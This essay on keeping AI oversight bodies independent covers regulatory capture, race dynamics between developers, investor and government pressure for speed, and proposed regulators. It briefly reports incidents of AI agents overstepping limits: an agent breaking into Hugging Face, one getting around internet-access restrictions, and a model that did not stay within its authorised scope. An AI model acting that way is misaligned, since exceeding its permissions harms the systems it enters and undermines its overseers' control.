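# Keeping AI oversight bodies independent of developers' market share and speed

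## What it means for an AI oversight body to be independent

An AI oversight body is an organisation that checks the companies developing artificial intelligence. It may be a government agency with legal powers, a public laboratory that tests models, an industry association that writes standards, a private auditor or a committee of a company's own directors. Most of the work concerns frontier models, the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, which are built by a few companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The subject drew wide attention in July 2026, when an AI agent running on two OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, an American platform for AI developers. Since then, companies and at least one government have announced plans for new oversight bodies.

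An oversight body is independent to the extent that its decisions do not depend on the wishes of whoever can reward or punish it. Its independence is separate from how much power it has.

### Five kinds of body and what they can order

The European Commission's AI Office is a regulator that enforces the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. *Article 92*, on the Commission's AI Act Service Desk website, allows the office to evaluate a model itself and the Commission to appoint independent experts to do so. *Article 93*, on the same website, allows the Commission to request that a provider comply with its duties, reduce a serious risk found in an evaluation, or restrict, withdraw or recall the model. A provider that ignores such a request, or refuses access to its model, risks a fine of up to 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher,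 according to ai-act-law.eu's *Art. 101 AI Act Fines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. The AI Act has no licensing step, so a developer can release a general-purpose model without waiting for the Commission's approval.

A government testing institute examines models but cannot give developers orders. The UK's AI Security Institute is the best-resourced example. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* notes that it has no direct regulatory powers, though the documents that OpenAI and Anthropic publish about their models both list vulnerabilities it found. It can tell a developer that a safeguard fails, but it cannot make the developer fix the safeguard or hold back the release. Australia's government proposes to keep testing and enforcement separate. Piper Alderman's *Mandatory AI Safety And Security Protections For Frontier AI* (2026) describes a plan in which a new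 regulator would impose penalties and the existing AI Safety Institute would supply technical expertise. There is no draft law yet.

Industry-funded standards bodies write rules for the companies that pay for them. Google, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft already have one such association, the Frontier Model Forum. OpenAI said on 15 September 2026 that it was working with Anthropic and Google on another, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI, Anthropic and Google are working to create an AI standards body* (2026). The new body, provisionally named the Standards Authority for Frontier AI, is modelled on FINRA, the industry-funded body that oversees American stockbrokers under a federal agency's supervision. Unlike FINRA, it would have no government oversight, and the three companies hope to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group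 Takes Shape*. 李's Chinese account of that reporting, *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动*, lists its intended tasks as supporting outside testing before release, setting rules for reporting incidents, accrediting auditors, and developing a common reading of the safety promises each company has already made. The membership rules are undecided. Without a law behind it, the authority could bind only the companies that agree to join, and could do little to one that left.

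Private auditors and evaluators, such as METR, a non-profit that tests frontier models, work by agreement with developers. They can do little more than publish a critical finding or decline to endorse a safety claim. Even that depends on the developer, because companies grant access at their own discretion, under non-disclosure agreements and one release at a time, as Nguyen, Tabassi and Duffy point out in *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator*. In November 2026, ten AI companies, including OpenAI and Anthropic but not Google or Meta, promised to permit some independent testing. BetaKit's *Government of Canada signs international declaration on AI safety and security* notes that nobody has yet explained how the promise would be enforced.

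Finally, some oversight bodies are inside the companies. In September 2024, OpenAI gave its Safety and Security Committee authority to delay a launch until the committee's safety concerns were resolved. Formally, the committee has more direct power over an unreleased model than the UK institute or METR has. But it oversees only OpenAI's models, and its members are directors of the company.

An oversight body that has either power over a release or distance from the developer does not necessarily have the other, so its designers have to secure both. The rest of this section is about distance.

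### Independence on paper and in practice

An oversight body is formally independent when a law or charter protects it, for example through fixed terms of office, secured funding and a ban on outside instructions. Its actual independence depends on whether it decides against those who could reward or punish it.

EU law shows how formal independence can differ from independence in practice. The Service Desk's *Article 70* requires national authorities to use their powers "independently, impartially and without bias", and governments to give them adequate money, staff and equipment. But the AI Office, not the national authorities, supervises frontier models. According to the definition that accompanies artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 64*, that office is a function of the Commission, with no separate legal existence. The EU treaties forbid commissioners to take instructions from any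 government, which gives the office some formal protection, but nothing protects it from the Commission's other business, including trade relations with the country where most frontier developers are based. *Brussels Gains New AI Act Enforcement Powers as Autonomous AI Tests Regulators* (Soares, 2026) reports that when Brussels announced an €890 million fine on Google under a different law, President Trump accused the EU of "robbing" American companies and warned that it would pay "a very big price", which officials will remember when they consider recalling an American model.

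It is hard to know in advance whether they would recall it anyway. A body shows actual independence only by making decisions that have a downside for it, and the office has had its full powers only since 2 August 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* dates its first formal requests for information to 24 August, while Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* dates them to 29 August. Requesting information carries little risk for the office, so these requests are weak evidence of how it would act when the risk was high. Independence also depends on capacity. The office's evaluation unit had 36 staff when the powers took effect, according to Stan's *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (2026). A unit of that size will often have to rely on evidence that developers supply,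 whatever legal right it has to gather its own.

Informal arrangements can also weaken a body's independence while its formal status stays the same. In November 2026, the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reported that officials at CAISSI, the American testing centre and nominally an independent division of the Commerce Department, had been asked to report informally to a White House office.

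That case concerns independence from government, which people often confuse with independence from industry. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) rightly treat the two as separate questions in *The UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report*. The United Nations panel they examine names its funders, which are three governments and a private fund with roots in technology wealth, but it does not disclose the amounts or conditions, or publish declarations of its members' interests. These omissions bear on its independence from industry. Its independence from government is also in question, because member states appoint its members and its reports follow a diplomatic calendar it does not control. Publishing every member's shareholdings would not give the panel control of that calendar. Tucker and colleagues stress that none of this is evidence of improper influence, but they object that outsiders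 cannot rule it out.

An oversight body can be independent of government or of developers without being independent of both. The planned Standards Authority for Frontier AI would be free of government but dependent on the companies it oversees. The UK institute is nearly the reverse, since its chief technology officer also advises the prime minister on AI. Transformer credits the institute with real influence across government, and such ties presumably help. They also let ministers put pressure on the institute, which would matter if ministers wanted a model released quickly.

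### Regulatory capture

Regulatory capture happens when a regulator comes to serve the industry it regulates instead of the public. The standard reference is *The Theory of Economic Regulation* (1971) by George Stigler, an economist at the University of Chicago. Stigler argued that, as a rule, an industry acquires regulation and has it run mainly for its own benefit. He rejected the view that regulation exists to protect the public and sometimes fails to do so.

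Stigler's argument starts from the state's power to compel, which is very valuable to any firm that can direct it. A favourable rule brings large gains to a few companies, while millions of people each pay a little for it, and few of them would find it worthwhile even to learn that the rule exists. Politicians need votes and money, and the companies can organise to deliver both. In return, an industry may seek subsidies, barriers against new competitors, limits on substitute products, or fixed prices. In one test, Stigler examined the weight limits that American states set for trucks in the early 1930s. Limits tended to be higher where farmers used many trucks, and lower where railways had more short-haul freight to lose to trucks. Safety and road wear could not fully explain this pattern.

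Stigler's theory fits some worries about AI better than others. It closely fits the fear, held by some people in the industry, that the new standards authority will become a barrier to entry, above all for developers of open models, whose parameters anyone can download. A body that served the large companies in this way might be very strict, at least towards newcomers. A different fear is that a body will approve its funders' own models too quickly, and evidence that it is strict with some companies does not rule this out.

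Stigler also explained capture in terms of votes and money, and later writers identified other ways it happens. Three of these ways matter for AI.

The simplest form of dependence is financial. The oversight body, or the politicians who control it, lose income if they displease the industry. Nguyen and colleagues compare developers who pay for their own evaluations to bond issuers who paid the agencies that rated their bonds, an arrangement that damaged public trust in the 2008 financial crisis.

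An individual official who hopes for a job at a developer has a reason to be agreeable, even if the agency's budget is safe. This incentive is strong in AI because so much of the expertise is in the companies. Nguyen and colleagues want rules that would stop people from using evaluation work as a step toward a job at a developer.

Regulators can be captured without any reward if they adopt the industry's view of the world because they identify with its people, respect their standing or move in the same circles. James Kwak, a legal scholar, called this cultural capture in a 2014 essay on the financial crisis. It is the hardest kind of capture to prove because the official sincerely believes the conclusion. The evidence a body relies on may show signs of it. Tucker and colleagues observe that the UN panel warned against safety assessments by developers, then based many of its own claims about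 AI capabilities on material from developers and organisations close to them. This need not be capture, since there may have been no better data, but relying on such material can lead a body to adopt developers' outlook.

The term "regulatory capture" is easily overused. Regulators and companies sometimes agree because the companies are right, and weak enforcement may reflect a small budget. Daniel Carpenter and David Moss, who edited *Preventing Regulatory Capture* (2014), therefore argue that proving capture requires showing that policy moved away from the public interest and that the industry's own efforts moved it, not just that the outcome pleased the industry.

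### An illustration: the blocking threshold

The simple model below uses invented numbers to make the idea of independence more exact. It does not estimate any real body's behaviour.

Suppose a body must either block the release of a model or allow it. Let p be the probability that the release causes serious harm, H the size of that harm, and B the public benefit of releasing now instead of later. Let K be what the body itself loses by blocking: fees, budget, future jobs for its staff, or access to the next model. All except p are in the same unit, and K counts at the weight it carries in the decision. A contract that is trivial to society may weigh heavily on an organisation that lives off it. The body blocks when

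p × H > B + K

Dividing by H gives the blocking threshold, the probability of harm above which the body steps in:

p > (B + K) / H

For H = 1,000 and B = 20, the table shows the threshold at three values of K and the decision on two releases, one with a 3% chance of serious harm and one with a 1.5% chance.

| What the body loses by blocking (K) | Blocking threshold | Release with p = 3% | Release with p = 1.5% |
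|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | Blocks | Allows |
| 30 | 5% | Allows | Allows |
| −10 | 1% | Blocks | Blocks |

With K = 0, the body weighs only the public's gains and losses. With K = 30, it allows the riskier release, which leaves the public 10 worse off on average because the expected harm is 30 and the benefit is only 20. K is negative when the body is blamed for every accident but never for a delay. It then blocks the safer release, where the expected harm is 15, and the public misses out on a net gain of 5.

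In this model, a body is independent if its K is near zero, however strict it is. The body with K = −10 is the strictest of the three, but its judgement is as biased as that of the body with K = 30. An independent body can also be lenient. If H were only 100, a body with K = 0 would block nothing below a 20% chance of harm. Governments can also be severe without an independent body. In June 2026 a US Commerce Department directive forced Anthropic to disable two models worldwide for 18 days. Tucker and colleagues note that the executive imposed and ended the suspension at its own discretion, not through a statutory process.

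The body's own stake, K, raises the threshold by the same proportion however large the possible harm, H, is. The threshold with a stake is 1 + K/B times the threshold without one, where B is the benefit of an early release. With K = 30, that ratio is 2.5. If H rises to 10,000, the thresholds with and without the stake fall to 0.5% and 0.2%, but the ratio stays the same.

The model leaves out that nobody knows p. Nguyen and colleagues write that there is no settled science of frontier assessment, and that results carry uncertainty that testers do not report. If honest estimates of p run from 1% to 4%, a body with a threshold of 2% can defend either decision. Under pressure, it can favour the lower estimates without raising its threshold.

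People also disagree about H and B. Some would count lost jobs and lost privacy as harms, while others would count only catastrophes. Some put a high value on a national lead in AI, which raises B. A body with no stake of its own that sincerely sets B at 50 has a threshold of 5%, the same as the body that sets B at 20 and stands to lose 30 by blocking, so the two would make identical decisions. To tell them apart, an outsider has to look at who pays each body, who employs its staff afterwards and who can shut it out of the next test.

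## Why developers, investors and governments favour speed

An oversight body has something to lose by blocking a release because others want it to go ahead. Developers want revenue and a lead over their rivals, investors want a return on money already spent, and governments want growth and an advantage over China. These interests are legitimate, and all three groups also have reason to fear an accident. Whoever designs an oversight body needs to know how strong each interest is and how it influences the people who decide.

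### The race between developers

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, modelled a race in which several teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. The model has four main variables:

- n is the number of teams.
- c is a team's capability, a random number between 0 and a maximum, μ. If μ is large, skill decides the race. If it is small, cutting precautions can decide it.
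- s is the level of safety a team chooses, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
- e is enmity, or how much a team minds another team's success. At e = 0 it does not care who wins, and at e = 1 a rival's success is as bad for it as a disaster.

The team with the highest capability minus safety (c − s) wins, so choosing more safety makes a team less likely to win. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s. A team values its own success at 1, a rival's success at 1 − e, and a disaster at 0, where e is the level of enmity between teams.

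A team that cuts its precautions a little is more likely to win, but a win is then more likely to end in disaster. When no team knows anyone's capability, including its own, these two effects balance at

s = μ / (e × n)

or at complete safety if the formula gives more than 1.

Suppose two teams with μ = 1 and e = 1 both start at complete safety (s = 1). A team that lowers s by 0.01 raises its chance of winning by about one percentage point. Winning is worth 1 and losing is worth nothing, so the team gains about 0.01. The cut also adds one percentage point to the chance of disaster in the half of cases where the team wins, a loss of 0.005. The gain is larger than the loss, so both teams lower s. As safety falls, a win is worth less because more wins end in disaster. At s = 0.5, the gain from another cut of 0.01 has fallen to 0.005, which equals the loss, so both teams stop. This is a Nash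 equilibrium, where neither team can gain by changing s alone. The chance of disaster is now 50%, and each team's expected payoff is 0.25, compared with 0.5 if both had stayed at complete safety.

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give these risks of disaster for μ = 1:

| Teams | Enmity | No team knows any capability | Each team knows only its own | Every team knows all of them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
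| 2 | 1 | 50% | 67% | 67% |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0% | 56% | 42% |
| 5 | 1 | 80% | 83% | 83% |
| 5 | 0.5 | 60% | 72% | 67% |

Adding teams usually makes the race more dangerous. Each team is less likely to win, so it is less likely to suffer from cutting its own precautions, while the advantage of cutting them stays the same. But more teams can lower the risk if skill matters a great deal and each team knows only its own capability, because only weak teams then cut precautions and the best of many teams is seldom weak.

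Armstrong and colleagues were surprised to find that information about capabilities also does harm. A team that knows it is weak has a reason to take more risks. If all teams know one another's capabilities, the leader's precautions depend on its lead over the second team, and a leader with a narrow lead takes almost none. In 2013 the researchers thought that AI teams were effectively ignorant of their own capabilities. Developers now compare their models on public benchmarks, so they are much closer to knowing one another's capabilities. An oversight body that publishes capability scores may add to the pressure for speed that it is supposed to resist, though it can probably publish findings about safeguards without that effect.

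The model describes a race with a single finish line, in which precautions make a win less likely to end in disaster but never help a team to win. In practice, developers release one AI system after another, and some buyers will pay for a safer one. The model is therefore a better guide to the direction of competitive pressure than to the size of the risk.

### What the companies did in 2026

Anthropic's conduct in February fits the model well. The company had promised to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but it dropped that promise and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026). This is close to how the leading team behaves in the model when all capabilities are public, because its caution then depends on the size of its lead.

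Anthropic has also argued that a pause by one laboratory would mainly change who the front-runner is. Downes (2026) repeats this remark in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, a commentary on the company's later proposals. The race model only partly supports the argument. Armstrong and colleagues did not study what happens when only one team commits to safety, but the effect can be calculated from their rules. In the two-team example with e = 1, if one team commits to complete safety and the other believes it, the other team can win without cutting safety as much. Its best level of safety rises from 0.5 to about 0.82, and the risk of disaster falls from 50% to about 12%. Even the committed team does better than before, because although it wins only a third of the time, none of its wins ends in disaster.

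Adding a third team removes most of this benefit. If the other two keep racing each other, one team's commitment lowers the risk only from about 67% to 50%. Several companies are at or near the frontier, so Anthropic's argument has some merit, but one company's restraint could still do more than Anthropic suggests.

OpenAI's conduct is harder to reconcile with a preference for speed. In the summer it paused training of its most capable model, GPT-6 Astra, for just over two weeks before a limited release, according to The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?*, and held back its largest planned training run. In September it paused other training of its most capable models after an agent got around restrictions on its internet access, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). It then shelved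 the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests, WSJ reports* (2026).

A company with a rival close behind would not pause if the race were all that mattered. Most likely, the break-in at Hugging Face made OpenAI think the danger was greater, and also meant that another accident would do it much more political damage. Both would be reasons to slow down even in a race. But the pauses came after the harm, and OpenAI itself decided when each would begin and end. They are evidence that a developer can slow down when it is frightened, but only weak evidence that it would do so because someone else warned it.

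Some chief scientists and co-founders at Anthropic, Google and OpenAI had already signed a July 2026 statement asking the US government to support an international effort to develop tools to "deliberately pace the frontier" of automated AI research. Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, published the text.

On 12 September Anthropic's chief executive went further, writing in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) that commercial incentives can produce a race to the bottom, and that developers must slow the rate at which they improve their models so that work on risk can keep up. He proposed that Anthropic first act alone by admitting outside evaluators to its offices. He then called for coordination among laboratories in democratic countries, and eventually for some agreement that included China, so that, in the terms of the race model, the teams would leave the equilibrium together.

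The replies, several of which The Indian Express collected, show how far each company was willing to go. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, agreed that "we need to pace the frontier" and matched the commitment on evaluators. Competition law generally forbids rivals from agreeing to hold back their products, so Amodei asked for antitrust waivers, but Altman said companies could begin without waiting for an exemption or legislation. Elon Musk wrote "Dario is right". His company sells data-centre capacity to Anthropic, as International Business Times' *Rivals Sam Altman and Elon Musk Rally Behind Dario Amodei's Call* notes, so he did not write purely as a competitor. Satya Nadella of Microsoft backed independent auditors but wanted the benefits of AI to spread faster, and warned against control by a handful of entities.

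Mark Zuckerberg was less persuaded. He suggested that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary and pointed out that Meta had delayed its own Muse model over safety and security concerns, according to ETV Bharat's *Zuckerberg Says Meta Delayed Muse AI Launch Over Safety Concerns* (2026). His position implies that each company can judge for itself. But the teams in the race model also judge for themselves, and in the two-team example their rational choices lead to a 50% chance of disaster.

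By December Amodei had published a second essay. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, lists its proposed principles for legislation, among them compulsory risk assessments, outside testing, and a speed limit meant to prevent AI systems from fully taking over their own improvement. A legal speed limit would bind even the companies that never promised anything.

### What investors stand to gain

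Reuters reported in *Anthropic revenue run rate tops $65 billion, source says* (2026) that Anthropic's revenue had reached an annual rate of more than $65 billion by the end of July. Axios' *OpenAI's annual recurring revenue nears $70B* (2026) cited unnamed sources for a slightly larger figure for OpenAI. Both figures are calculated by projecting recent sales over a whole year, which assumes that customers stay.

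Anthropic's sales run at about $5.4 billion a month. Delaying one model would not cost the company all of that, since older models would go on selling, but at that rate a few weeks matter. The European Union's maximum fine, 3% of annual turnover, equals eleven days' revenue. If ignoring the European Commission were worth more than that to a developer, the fine alone would not deter it, and the Commission would have to rely on its power to restrict or recall the model.

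Spending on equipment is larger still. Alphabet, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta planned about $725 billion of capital spending for 2026, according to Tom's Hardware's *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* (2026). Much of this goes into data centres full of chips that lose value within a few years. Owners bear most of a data centre's cost even when it is idle, so they want new models to run there soon.

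Share sales add to the deadlines developers face. Fudan University's *Why is Anthropic Calling for a Pause in Frontier Model R&D?* (2026) notes that Anthropic had reportedly filed confidentially for a public offering, at a valuation near $1 trillion, days before it called in June for a slower pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, adds that the company has had two profitable quarters in a row and talks of a potential market of $30 trillion. He argues that even if Amodei's concern is genuine, the industry should not police itself. That seems right whatever anyone's motives, because a company about to sell shares has reasons both to look cautious and to keep its release dates, and outsiders cannot tell which is stronger.

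Companies can also make investors wait for a public listing. On the day of Amodei's essay, Altman said that OpenAI would not go public in 2026 because concerns about AI safety made a listing "ill-advised". Later that month, the company was nonetheless seeking at least $30 billion at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion, according to Reuters' *OpenAI targets $30 billion funding at $1.4 trillion valuation, Bloomberg News reports* (2026). Raising money privately postpones the quarterly scrutiny of a listing, but the new shareholders will still expect a return.

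### AI money in the 2026 elections

Investors and developers also spent heavily on both sides of the American midterm elections of November 2026. Most of the money went through super PACs, committees that may spend unlimited amounts on elections if they do not coordinate with candidates.

The Leading the Future network favours light regulation and a single national law that would override state laws. *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* (Stan, 2026) reports that the venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz each gave it $25 million. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. The rival network, Public First, supports stricter oversight. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First's non-profit arm, according to Libnanews' *Democratic primacy of 2028*. That was half of what the arm had raised by the count in Scripps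 News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election*. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) says that Anthropic prohibited spending the money on elections. Such a gift can still free other donors' money for campaigning.

The totals vary by source. NDTV Profit's *AI Safety Advocates Make Gains After $110 Million Midterm Fight* gives totals of more than $63 million for Public First, by the group's own count, and at least $54 million for Leading the Future. Stan cites a tracker run by the writer Molly White that puts all AI super PACs at $79 million across 68 House and Senate seats. That figure leaves out state contests, such as the Florida governor's race, where Leading the Future spent over $2 million. By 14 October, Leading the Future's main committee had paid out $52.16 million, but $47 million of that went to other committees, so adding those payments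 to what the recipients later spent counts the same dollars twice.

Meta separately planned to spend $65 million on state-level contests, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Tech titans pour $50 million into super PAC to elect AI-friendly candidates* (2026). Andreessen and Horowitz also each gave $2.5 million to President Trump's super PAC, according to UA.News' *Super PAC Trumpa wydał 471 mln dolarów na wybory w USA*.

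It is unclear whether the money changed many results. Leading the Future's candidates won 41 of 48 races, with two still uncalled, and Public First's won 10 of 17, but Leading the Future had put much of its money into safe seats. Sledge found in late October that only 5% of the networks' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Their largest fight was over a Democratic congressional primary in which Alex Bores, a co-author of New York's AI safety law, was running. Leading the Future spent about $8 million against him and Public First about $15 million for him. He lost to a candidate who had also campaigned on AI safety. Leading the Future lost its biggest bet on a competitive general election, in South Carolina. Its Florida candidate won, but he came out in favour of state AI rules that the network's funders oppose.

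Election victories may be a poor measure of influence, however. A bill to create an American regulator would in practice need 60 votes in the Senate, as the spokesman for Leading the Future pointed out after the election. Opponents can therefore block it with 41 senators, while supporters need both houses and the president. This makes a modest amount of influence more useful to opponents of an oversight body than to its supporters. Public opinion favours the supporters. NDTV Profit cites an exit poll in which two-thirds of voters expected AI to do society more harm than good. It also cites a former White House adviser who thinks members of Congress will fear those voters more than they fear AI money.

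### Why governments want speed

The American government's most prominent argument for speed is China. President Trump rejected Amodei's proposed slowdown, saying that "whoever wins AI wins", according to Alberto in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, and the Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper, called the same proposal an attempt to curb China's AI development. Trump and the newspaper each treated a slowdown as an advantage for the other's country. In the race model, such high enmity makes both sides cut precautions.

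Alberto thinks that Chinese developers are too far behind for the West to lose its advantage by slowing down. If he is right, the United States has room for precautions. But an official who accepts this still has to worry that the estimate is wrong, and may expect more blame for losing the lead than for taking a risk that turned out to be harmless. That can make a government favour speed even when it believes it is ahead.

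Governments also favour speed because they want economic growth and tax revenue. Data centres bring construction work and, in places such as Loudoun County in Virginia, a large share of local tax revenue. The British department that sponsors the AI Security Institute is also responsible for encouraging AI investment. In February 2025 it renamed the institute, replacing "Safety" with "Security", and on the same day announced an agreement with Anthropic on using AI in public services. The department was therefore paying for tests of Anthropic's models while seeking the company's help with public services, though nothing suggests that the agreement changed a test result.

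Armed forces are also customers of AI developers. In July 2025 the US Defense Department awarded contracts worth up to $200 million each to Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. A government that plans to use a model for intelligence or war has its own reason to want it early, and perhaps to keep an evaluator's findings secret.

Governments do not always favour speed. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* reports that the Trump administration has resisted anything like "an FDA for AI" (the FDA is the American agency that approves medicines), but that fears about cyberattacks led it to intervene twice against American companies' models in the summer of 2026. Security officials want their own side to have a dangerous capability first and everyone else to have it late or never. An oversight body that answers to them might get orders to hurry one month and to stop the next.

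### When large developers want strict rules

Developers sometimes support regulation. Amodei, Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind had published proposals for it by the summer of 2026, and Axios observes that the people with the most to lose from a slowdown were lobbying hardest for rules. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, Amodei complained that political institutions move far too slowly for AI, and he wants a federal agency that could, from its first day, block a release.

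Strict rules can nevertheless benefit a large company. Many compliance costs are fixed, so a small developer pays about as much per model as a large one. If certifying a model cost $50 million (an invented figure), that would be less than 0.1% of Anthropic's annualised revenue but half the revenue of a start-up that sells $100 million a year. The start-up might leave the market or sell itself to a larger rival, which would then have one fewer competitor. Axios notes that OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts for a complicated certification process, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder.

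*Law Proofing the Future* (2026) warns that lawmakers who hurry to protect the public from AI may expose it to regulatory capture instead. Rapid innovation, concentrated resources and the industry's advantage in information make capture easier, and a regulator that lacks expertise has to seek it from the dominant companies. This is a better reason to give a regulator its own experts than to do without one, because those companies have the same advantages when nobody regulates them.

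The proposals are some evidence against the charge of self-interest. Lawfare points out that Amodei has repeatedly asked for lighter rules for small companies away from the frontier, and the three chief executives' plans cover only a small class of the most powerful models. A rule limited to that class would mainly burden large developers, but it would still protect them from well-funded newcomers and open-model developers who are about to reach the frontier. How much protection it gave would depend largely on the capability threshold and on who pays for the tests.

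Other industries might want an AI regulator to be slow. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) argues that AI threatens the economic interests of lawyers, healthcare, media companies and universities, so a central regulator is at risk of capture by these groups as well as by AI companies. A regulator captured by these groups would block too much, and the public would lose the benefits. A designer who guards only against pressure from developers would miss this risk.

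### How companies influence policy

Experts have tended to mention other channels of industry influence before campaign donations, which may get so much attention because they are easy to count. *How Do AI Companies "Fine-Tune" Policy?* (Wei, Ezell, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2024) reports interviews with 17 AI policy specialists about whether and how the industry tries to capture American regulation. Fifteen named agenda-setting, or influencing which questions policymakers consider at all. Thirteen named advocacy, and ten named academic capture, in which the industry shapes research. Nine named information management, or control over what outsiders can learn. Seven mentioned the companies' social standing, and seven their influence on the media. The interviewees worried mainly about an absence of regulation, weak regulation, and regulation that served some goals at the expense of others.

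These numbers show what 17 people considered important, but they don't measure how much each channel changed policy. The interviews took place before the AI super PACs existed, so people interviewed now might rank campaign money higher. Agenda-setting would probably stay near the top, since the heads of three leading developers have now drafted much of what Washington is debating.

Later research looks at specific channels of influence. Yew and Judge (2025), in *Anti-Regulatory AI*, argue that companies can use safety work, such as evaluations and benchmarks, to steer regulators towards voluntary standards that the industry controls. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) examines how evidence reaches regulators through public comments, which anyone may submit in writing before an agency makes a rule. Yackee and Yackee (2006), in *A Bias Towards Business?*, studied almost 1,700 comments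 on more than 30 American federal rules in other industries and found that only business commenters influenced the final rules. An AI agency would be at least as exposed to this influence, because developers hold most of the data that a persuasive comment needs.

### The case for speed

Speed has public benefits, and an overseer that ignores them will make bad decisions. Amodei believes that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years, and writes that his father died of a disease that became curable only a few years later. In the blocking threshold, such benefits belong in B, the public's gain from an early release. It is hard to know how much of this gain a particular delay would lose. Holding back a model for a month does not delay a cure by a month if clinical trials take years anyway, while a model that helps defenders repair software might be useful on its first day. Fortune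 (2026) reported that Amodei considers the most accurate criticism of AI companies to be that they have not yet delivered on their big promises, which is a reason to ask for evidence of each model's benefits.

A second argument is that liability already makes developers careful, because a company that expects to pay for the harm it causes will weigh that harm without a regulator. Liability deters a company only up to the value of what it can lose, a limit that economists of law call the judgment-proof problem. Suppose a developer worth $1 trillion considers a release with a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The public's expected loss is $50 billion, but the company can lose at most $1 trillion, so its own expected loss is $10 billion. If the release would earn it $20 billion, it goes ahead. Liability works better for smaller harms, provided that a court can trace them to the developer.

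Reputation is the third restraint. Amodei calls it a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety. There is some evidence that people can hold a company to account for its conduct. Brockman backed out of a second $25 million donation to Leading the Future after OpenAI's employees protested. But customers see whether a model works and rarely learn how close it came to an accident. An accident at one company also harms its rivals' reputations, so the company at fault bears only part of the damage. Liability and reputation are therefore most useful against frequent, visible harms of moderate size. An oversight body can leave more of those harms to courts and customers and reserve its power to delay for rare, very large ones. This would also slow development less.

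### How each interest reaches an overseer

| Interest | What it wants | How it can reach an oversight body |
|---|---|---|
| Developers in a close race | Early release | Control of access to models and test data; jobs for the body's staff; framing of the policy agenda; comments on draft rules |
| Investors | Growth in revenue and a successful share sale | Donations to the politicians who set the body's powers and budget; pressure on company directors who sit on safety committees |
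| Governments competing with China | A national lead | Appointments, budgets, and formal or informal instructions |
| Governments as promoters and customers | Investment, tax revenue and military use | Ministries that both sponsor the body and court or buy from developers |
| Large developers facing new rivals | Rules that are costly for newcomers | Drafting of technical standards; funding and governance of industry bodies |
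| Industries that AI threatens | Delay | Lobbying of legislators and of the body itself |

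## Choosing the kind of body

In June and July 2026, the heads of three leading laboratories each proposed a different kind of oversight body. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wants a federal agency like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which certifies American aircraft. Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind wants an industry-funded standards body like FINRA, which oversees stockbrokers. Sam Altman of OpenAI wants an international forum modeled partly on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which inspects nuclear sites. The kind of body chosen affects K, what the body itself loses by blocking a release.

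| | Amodei's agency | Hassabis's standards body | Altman's forum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | Taxpayers, if it copies the FAA | Mostly the developers | Member governments, if it copies the IAEA |
| Who appoints | The president and Senate, if it copies the FAA | Unspecified, though most directors would be independent | Governments, at least for their own representatives |
| Who can stop a release | The agency, perhaps only through a court | The body, once its tests are compulsory | The forum could deny access to those who break its rules |
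| Is submission compulsory? | Yes, for large developers | Not at first | No, but members get access to models |
| Likely effect on K | Little pressure from fees, more from politics | High K while developers can leave, lower afterwards | High K, because blocking a model deprives members of it |

### Amodei's federal agency

Amodei compares frontier models to cars, aircraft and drugs, which a modern economy needs but which can kill many people if their makers are careless. He wants compulsory tests for four dangers: cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control over AI systems, and automated research that makes the other three worse. A government agency, or private organisations it authorises, would run the tests, and the government could block or reverse a release. His proposal went far beyond anything Washington was seriously considering, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government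 should block dangerous AI* (2026).

Anthropic's *Advanced AI Framework* (2026) would place the duties on developers that train models with more than 10²⁵ computing operations and either earn over $500 million a year from AI or spend over $1 billion a year on AI research. Most start-ups would be exempt.

These details are less like the FAA than Amodei's essay suggests. An airline cannot carry passengers in a new type of aircraft until the FAA has certified it. Under the framework, the agency would step in when it found one of four violations:

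- The developer has not completed and published the required reports and evaluations.
- The outside evaluator was unqualified or had a conflict of interest.
- The evaluator had too little time or access.
- The developer's risk assessment or the outside evaluation found a significant risk of catastrophe despite the safeguards.

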